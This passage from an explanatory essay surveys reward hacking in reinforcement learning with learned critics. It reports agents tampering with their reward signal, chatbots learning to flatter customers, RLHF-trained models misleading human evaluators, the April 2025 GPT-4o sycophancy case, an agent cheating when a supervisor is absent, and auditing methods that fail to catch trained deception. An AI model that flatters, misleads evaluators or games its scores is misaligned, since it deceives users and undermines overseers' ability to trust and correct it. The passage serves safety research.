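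They trained their chatbots with simulated customers and then tested two of them on 200 people in an online study. Participants rated the service on a scale from 1 to 5, once before and once after learning whether their purchase met their needs:

| Training feedback | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
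| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked both chatbots about equally at first. The one trained on immediate ratings had learned to make a good impression, and on average its customers would have done better to buy nothing. Hindsight training also helped outside shopping. It raised the average score on a general set of tests for made-up facts from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings lowered it slightly.

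Farquhar and colleagues reply that flattering a customer is a single-step hack, which MONA was never meant to prevent. They argue that hindsight feedback encourages multi-step hacks, as their frozen-model experiment showed, and that foresight approval will be safer for systems far more capable than people. Other methods, such as giving overseers AI assistance, would then be needed to address flattery.

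The two experiments are more alike than this disagreement suggests. In both, an agent writes a text, a reader acts on it, and the result determines the agent's score. Scoring the agent on the actual result removes errors in the evaluator's forecast but leaves errors in the measure of success. The shopping score correctly measured whether the customer got a suitable product, so using the result corrected the customer's false hopes. In the loan experiment, using the result taught the agent to discriminate because the score rewarded discrimination.

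The shopping study also gave the chatbot little opportunity to carry out a longer scheme. Although the chatbot can't use persuasion to get a more favourable forecast from the world model, it could still learn to exploit a fixed error in it. If the world model wrongly treated every television from one brand as having 8K resolution, training would favour recommending that brand. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

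### Asking about one action while taking another

Outcomes can also corrupt the score itself, for example when an agent changes the number its training algorithm receives. Uesato, Kumar, Ngo and colleagues (2020) designed a one-step method for this problem in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*.

At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to score the other. The algorithm updates the policy using only that score. The action carried out can still corrupt the score, but the corrupted score now applies to whichever action the agent happened to ask about.

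Suppose an agent chooses between working, which deserves a score of 1, and tampering, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score comes back. It chooses each half the time:

| Action | Score if the agent asks about the action it takes | Average score if it asks about a separate action |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With separate questions, tampering raises both averages by 5, so working keeps its lead of 1. In general, let $k$ be the action in the question, $\delta(s,k)$ its honest score and $c$ the corruption caused by the action taken. Since the agent draws the two actions independently, the average update is

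$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

The final factor is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some lowers others. The corruption therefore cancels on average.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the agent's score, which the agent can change by pushing or carrying the blocks.

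| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step training on approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| One-step training on decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL with scores the agent can't change | 6% | 14.8 |

The one-step results in the table come from policy-gradient methods, while the ordinary RL agents used Q-learning. One-step Q-learning agents tampered in 26% of episodes without decoupling and 12% with it. By either comparison, one-step training accounted for most of the reduction in tampering. Agents trained on ordinary approval tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but didn't go looking for them. The agent with a tampering detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without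 setting off the detector.

Decoupling depends on the strong assumption that tampering changes the score for every question equally. Uesato and colleagues think this often won't hold. An action might raise the score only for questions about itself, for instance by persuading the overseer that this action is good. The overseer also has to judge actions that the agent never takes, and so can't wait to see how they turn out.

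Farquhar and colleagues say that decoupled approval has a similar aim to MONA but depends on stronger assumptions. They also connect it to their frozen-model experiment, where the source of the score was separate from the agent in training and the agent still learned to exploit it. Decoupling protects an accurate score from interference before it reaches the agent, but it doesn't help if the score was wrong to begin with, as it was for the slanted loan applications.

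The apple experiment was presented as a test of approval, but it also tests an outcome-trained critic. The approval came from a Q-network rather than a person. The network had learned from true rewards in a version of the world where the agent couldn't change its score, and it stayed fixed while the new agents trained. A one-step actor with this critic got a return of 13.7, which was 93% of the return of the agent with protected scores, and tampered no more often than that agent. A critic trained on scores the agent could change would have had the same corrupted data as the ordinary RL agent, which tampered in 78% of episodes.

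## What happens when the critic is wrong, and can the damage be limited?

An actor that always takes the highest-scoring action tends to pick actions that its critic overrates. The losses can add up over a long task, and they can be severe if the actor has many options to search within a single step. If the critic is a separate component, designers can freeze it, make its scores more conservative, shorten its horizon or inspect it. Each measure works only against some kinds of error, and most make the agent less capable.

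### Why the best score is usually too high

Suppose two actions are each worth 1, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 0.7 or 1.3 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. But the higher estimate is 1.3 unless both are low, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages $0.75 \times 1.3 + 0.25 \times 0.7 = 1.15$. With ten actions, the highest estimate averages almost 1.3. This effect is called the optimiser's curse.

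The actor loses nothing here because both actions are equally good, but it does lose when the critic overrates an action and the actor picks it over a better one. If the critic correctly scores one action at 1, but is equally likely to score another, worth 0.8, at 0.5 or 1.1, the actor takes the worse action half the time.

A critic that learns optimal values can also spread such errors. Its target for an action includes the highest estimate in the next state, which tends to be too high for the same reason. Suppose taking the highest estimate adds 0.15 in every state and the discount factor is 0.9. Each estimate gains $0.9 \times 0.15$ from the next state, $0.9^2 \times 0.15$ from the one after that, and so on. These add up to 1.35, nine times the original excess.

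When the actor tries an overrated action, it normally earns less than the critic predicted, and the critic lowers its estimate. This correction comes too late if the first attempt does irreversible harm, and it doesn't happen if the critic has stopped learning. It also doesn't help if the reward itself is wrong. In the camera example, blocking the camera leads to the high reward that the critic predicts, so the critic has no reason to lower its estimate.

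### How much can small errors cost?

A classical result limits the damage. Suppose the critic's state values are never more than $\varepsilon$ away from the optimal values $V^*$, and the actor always takes the action with the highest expected immediate reward plus discounted next-state value. Its expected return then falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

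In the worst case for a single decision, the critic overrates the state the actor moves to by $\varepsilon$ and underrates the state it should have moved to by $\varepsilon$. The actor multiplies next-state values by $\gamma$, so these errors can lead it to choose an action that is worse by up to $2\gamma\varepsilon$. If it makes this mistake at every step, the discounted losses add up to at most $2\gamma\varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots)$, which equals the bound $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss can reach 1.98, almost 200 times the largest error in any one value.

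A longer horizon loosens the bound in two ways. More mistakes can add up, and the values themselves become larger and harder to estimate. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)$. The last column of this table assumes that the critic's largest error is 1% of that return:

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Greatest loss if ε = 0.01 | Greatest loss if ε is 1% of the largest return |
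|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.18 | 18% of the largest return |
| 0.96 | 25 steps | 0.48 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1.98 | 198% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 19.98 | 1,998% |

A limit above 100% guarantees nothing, since no agent can lose more than the whole return. These limits describe the worst case, and real losses are often much smaller. TD-Gammon played well with inaccurate values because its errors for similar positions largely cancelled out.

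The guarantee depends on $\varepsilon$, the largest error in any state, but training reduces the average error over the states in the data. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues in the discussion of the 2022 essay *Why Agent Foundations?* that if a proxy is within $\varepsilon$ of the true goal everywhere, choosing the option with the highest proxy score loses at most $2\varepsilon$. So when optimising a proxy ends badly, the proxy must have been far from the goal somewhere. Wentworth concludes that such failures come from poor generalisation, not from approximation itself.

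### How much search fits into one step?

A discount factor of zero limits how far ahead training looks, but not how many actions the actor compares. A single step can be a move on a grid, an email, a computer program or a complete business plan. Even a 20-word text drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has $10^{80}$ possible versions. A one-step actor can therefore search very hard for an action its critic misjudges.

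Suppose one action is worth 1 and the critic scores it correctly. All the alternatives are worthless. The critic correctly scores 99% of them at 0 but gives the other 1% a score of 2, so its average error on the alternatives is only 0.02. The actor looks at a random selection of alternatives and takes whatever scores highest:

| Alternatives considered | Chance of choosing a worthless action | Average score of the choice | Average true value |
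|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The critic is equally accurate in every row. More search raises the score and lowers the true value, so a developer who watched only the score would think the agent was improving.

The same pattern appears in language models trained one reply at a time to maximise the score of a reward model fitted to human ratings. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a language model to write summaries and varied how far training could move it from its starting point. As they loosened this limit, the reward model's scores kept rising, but human raters liked the summaries more at first and then less.

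Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect more systematically in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones to imitate it. Optimising answers for a small model's score at first raised the score the large model gave them, then lowered it. This could happen even when the researchers didn't train the language model further, but only sampled many answers and kept the one the small model scored highest.

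Sometimes the evaluators are people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) trained models with a reward based on human preferences, then tested them on difficult questions about long texts. The training made the models better at convincing human evaluators to accept wrong answers. A model can do this with a single persuasive answer, without planning over several turns.

A widely used product had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the model enthusiastically encouraging a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. The update had added a reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards. The offline benchmarks looked good and users in comparison tests preferred the new version, but some expert testers said the model felt off.

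*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) separates two sources of error. The objective that developers write down is only a proxy for what they want, and training doesn't reliably produce a model that pursues even this objective. A learned critic can be wrong in both ways, since it may be trained on a flawed reward and may also predict that reward badly. The paper argues that a model that behaves roughly as intended in many situations can still fail seriously when strong optimisation magnifies these errors.

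### Should an agent aim for its critic's approval?

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, thinks designers should avoid this arrangement altogether. His 2022 essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* considers systems in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. If the actor cares only about the grader's output, it has a reason to look for plans that the grader wrongly rates highly. It doesn't need to tamper with the grader physically, since exploiting a flaw in its evaluation works just as well.

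Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. One version of the son wants to do whatever she would rate highly, and another wants to work hard. At first they behave alike. As the first version becomes cleverer, he notices that his mother likes the gym teacher and overrates plans that involve spending time near the teacher. Eventually he finds a meaningless gesture that would make her give a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The second version has no interest in such tricks, because they wouldn't involve hard work.

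The argument applies to any actor that takes whatever action its critic scores highest, but it is stronger when the actor can search more widely. An actor choosing between two squares in a corridor has almost no opportunity to exploit the critic's errors, and one that writes long plans has far more. One advantage of a one-step actor is that designers can redirect it by correcting its critic, but the actor will also follow any error they haven't corrected.

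Turner doesn't object to using a grader during training to give an agent good values of its own. Shah questioned whether this alternative is safer. Designers who want an agent to value diamonds might accidentally reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, and the agent would then work hard for the wrong thing. In Shah's view, every proposal depends on some source of information about what is good, and strong selection can exploit errors in that source. A grader also only has to be robust enough that this particular agent can't exploit its mistakes.

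Turner replied that imperfect values differ from an imperfect grader because an agent with values of its own doesn't try to find errors in them. An agent that wants diamonds would avoid fooling itself, since that would leave it with fewer diamonds. It would also consider only a few plans, as people do, instead of searching every possible one. Shah answered that considering few plans doesn't by itself make an agent safe, because something still has to select those few.

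Other participants thought planning would be too useful to give up, so researchers would have to make it safe. One pointed out that people search through only a few ideas and still fall for cults and strange ideologies, and that a very capable AI system might search as much as a whole society. Another suggested choosing actions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. But if the critic overrates a bad action by a wide margin, this rule will still choose it almost every time.

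They also disagreed about how easy it is to recognise a bad plan. Wentworth argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that checking other people's work is usually hard. Most of the things in Wentworth's house, such as the keyboard and the refrigerator, probably have flaws that buyers would pay to avoid but don't notice, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Similarly, training an actor on a critic's score doesn't discourage flaws that the critic misses.

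Outcomes don't always reveal the flaws either. Wentworth gives the example of a product that works only if 100 workers all do their jobs correctly. If it fails, nobody can tell from the failure which worker made the mistake. A critic trained on outcomes has the same difficulty unless its training includes many similar attempts.

People who replied to Wentworth pointed out that a purchase can be worthwhile even if the product could be better. Software reviewers can also reject code they don't understand, so the main danger is code that looks right but isn't. Another reply gives a reason why a critic may have a harder job than an actor. A programmer can stay with familiar methods, but a reviewer has to deal with whatever other people write. A critic likewise has to judge every action the actor might propose.

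### Freezing the critic and screening its experience

Because the critic is separate from the actor, the actor can exploit its errors, but designers can also control it. The simplest measure is to stop the critic from learning, so that it can't learn to value a hack the actor discovers later. This assumes that its current value estimates are good enough for every situation the actor will reach. The critic also can't learn from new experience, so its existing errors become permanent.

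In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) let the critic keep learning but screen what it learns from. In four of their seven tasks, they applied this to a form of Q-learning, where the agent is a one-step actor that follows a far-sighted critic.

The check begins when the agent receives a reward that differs noticeably from what its reward model predicted. The system makes two temporary copies of the agent and trains both for the same amount, but includes the new experience in only one copy's training. It then simulates how each copy would behave and scores the results with the current reward model and critic, which stay fixed for the comparison. The system discards the new experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower, and keeps it otherwise. The real agent, its reward model and its critic then resume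 learning.

In one task, the agent is meant to move a box upwards, but pressing a certain tile gives a spurious reward of 5. The agent can collect the most reward by pressing this tile repeatedly, which moves the box down. The ordinary Q-learning agent learned to do this. With screening, the system rejected the experiences that led to this strategy, because its current estimates still rated moving the box up more highly. When Opryshko and colleagues changed the task so that collecting the 5 didn't interfere with moving the box up, the system accepted every experience and the agent learned the best policy.

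The screened agents never saw the true reward, but across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks they did about as well as agents trained on it. In the robot tasks, the screened agents did much better than agents that stopped learning after initial training.

The paper proves a guarantee like the one for a single choice. If each copy's score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true expected return, accepting an experience lowers the true return of the resulting copy by at most $2\varepsilon$, and the system never rejects an experience that would raise the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$. The guarantee covers one experience at a time, so many small losses can still add up.

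The error $\varepsilon$ has two sources. If the simulation runs for $n$ steps with an exact world model, then

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n\,\varepsilon_Q$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error in the reward model and $\varepsilon_Q$ the largest error in the critic. Longer simulations rely less on the critic and more on the reward model. When the world model is also learned, its own errors build up and limit how many steps are useful.

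Opryshko and colleagues also tested a frozen reward model without the screening. It was enough in five of the seven tasks but failed where the model contained errors, because freezing preserved the errors and optimisation then exploited them. In one of the failed tasks, the agent learned to cheat when a supervisor was absent. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above anything the robot could achieve, while its real performance collapsed.

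How long each copy trains before the comparison also matters. Comparing the agent just before and after a single update was unreliable, because by the time a new experience changes the agent's behaviour, the critic has already learned to value the hack. Training the temporary copies for longer lets the system detect the change in behaviour while its real critic still has the old values.

Screening relies on the current estimates already favouring the intended behaviour. In the camera example, suppose these estimates come from episodes in which nobody blocked the camera, and the reward model predicts 1 for any delivery. A copy that learns about the double reward will block the camera. The fixed estimates give this plan 0.9, compared with 1 for delivering immediately, so the system rejects it. But if the reward model predicts twice as much reward for two boxes as for one, the reward of 2 will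 match the prediction and the system will accept the experience without a check. Opryshko and colleagues note that their method would also not stop the boat that circles to collect rewards if the reward model had already learned to value those rewards.

The initial data therefore has to be free of hacks. In the grid worlds, the researchers made hacking impossible while they collected the data. For the robots, they collected data from random behaviour, which rarely triggered the hack. Without any initial training, the screened agent hacked as much as an ordinary one. Designers who can't recognise a hack will find it hard to guarantee that their data contains none.

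A world model can also give misleading results. In one task, an agent can put a bucket on its head and see watered tomatoes everywhere. Screening worked in that task only when the simulation tracked the real tomatoes. Most of the experiments used the true rules of the environment for these simulations. The main practical drawback was that training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

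### Making the critic pessimistic

Designers can also train several critics and use the lower estimates, since wide disagreement between critics is a sign that some of the estimates are unreliable. Suppose five critics score a familiar action at 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and an unfamiliar one at 0.3, 0.4, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.5. The unfamiliar action has the higher average, at 1.5 against 1. But the two lowest scores average 0.95 for the familiar action and 0.35 for the unfamiliar one, so a rule that uses only those scores chooses the familiar action.

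*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated four-legged robot. Its critics estimate the probability that the robot will get through the next short period without a failure, rather than predicting reward, and the system averages the most pessimistic estimates. When a proposed movement would lower the predicted safety too much, a filter changes it as little as possible. The actor also learns to choose movements that need little correction.

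Ju and colleagues tested the robot with random errors in its movements, sudden pushes and uneven ground. It completed more test runs than either a robot trained with ordinary PPO or one with a learned safety rule that looks only one step ahead. The comparison covers the whole design, so it doesn't show how much the pessimism contributed. Greater disagreement among the critics lowers the safety estimate, but it also makes the filter's corrections smaller.

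Pessimism, which means taking the lowest of several critics' estimates, works only if the critics make different mistakes. Five critics trained on the same flawed reward would all value a double delivery at 2, so taking the lowest estimate would change nothing. Random errors are easier to catch because a different critic is likely to be wrong each time.

Pessimism biases the system against anything unfamiliar. Critics may disagree about a good new strategy as well as a dangerous one, so a pessimistic system avoids both. It would probably have rejected a move like AlphaGo's move 37 if only some of the critics had rated it highly.

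### Limiting how far the critic looks

A shorter horizon leaves fewer mistakes to add up and makes the critic's prediction easier. Ju and colleagues varied the horizon of their safety critic and found that 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With a shorter horizon, the critic missed failures that took longer to develop. At 50 steps, it fitted its training conditions too closely and became too cautious on unfamiliar ground. The filter then interfered too often, which lowered the robot's reward and sometimes its success rate.

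All these results come from simulation and concern a critic that watches for failures. The actor still learned by ordinary RL, with a separate value function for its reward. The experiment therefore supports the claim that predictions over longer horizons generalise less well, but it doesn't test whether a shorter horizon prevents reward hacks.

In principle, a critic that adds up only the next 25 rewards, without adding its own estimate of later ones, gives no credit to a step whose reward comes 30 steps later. A critic that does add this estimate, like the one Tian and colleagues trained, can still credit a step for much later rewards, as in the corridor example.

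Limiting the critic's horizon also relies on harmful strategies taking longer to pay off than useful ones. A half-second horizon is enough to prevent many of a robot's falls, but a critic with a similarly short one would assign no value to reading documentation before writing code. The limit can therefore remove the ability that designers added the critic to provide.

### Auditing the critic

Designers can test how a separate critic scores an action without letting the agent take it. For example, they can give the critic a case where the camera is blocked. If it scores blocking the camera at 1.8 and delivering at 1, they have found the problem before the actor exploits it. When the actor and critic share most of their network, designers can still check the critic's scores, but correcting them may also change the actor.

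The value of such an audit depends on which actions the auditors check. Suppose a critic badly overrates one action in 10,000. Auditors who check 1,000 random actions have about a 10% chance of finding a bad one, while an actor that searches 10,000 has a 63% chance. Auditors would do better to search for high-scoring actions themselves and examine those. They would have to search at least as thoroughly as the actor. They would also have to recognise a bad action when they see it, which Wentworth thinks is often difficult. If they reject every high-scoring action that they don't understand, the agent also loses good strategies that people can't explain.

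Looking inside the network might reveal problems that no list of test questions would find. Bush and colleagues could read and edit plans inside a Sokoban agent, which suggests that researchers may be able to learn what a critic's high scores depend on. But they were studying a small puzzle with known rules, and they knew what kind of plan to look for. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* also reports that probes, a leading method for detecting models deliberately trained to mislead, did not carry over to models that had learned to mislead as an unintended result of training.

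How designers use an audit affects how long it stays reliable. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that an AI system is more likely to exploit a helper model if it trains on the helper's output or understands its own situation. Exploitation is less likely if the helper does a separate job, such as using interpretability to look for unwanted internal goals. A critic used for training is therefore at greater risk of being exploited than an auditing tool whose results designers keep out of the actor's score. Farquhar and colleagues warn against training on a monitor's alarms for a similar reason.
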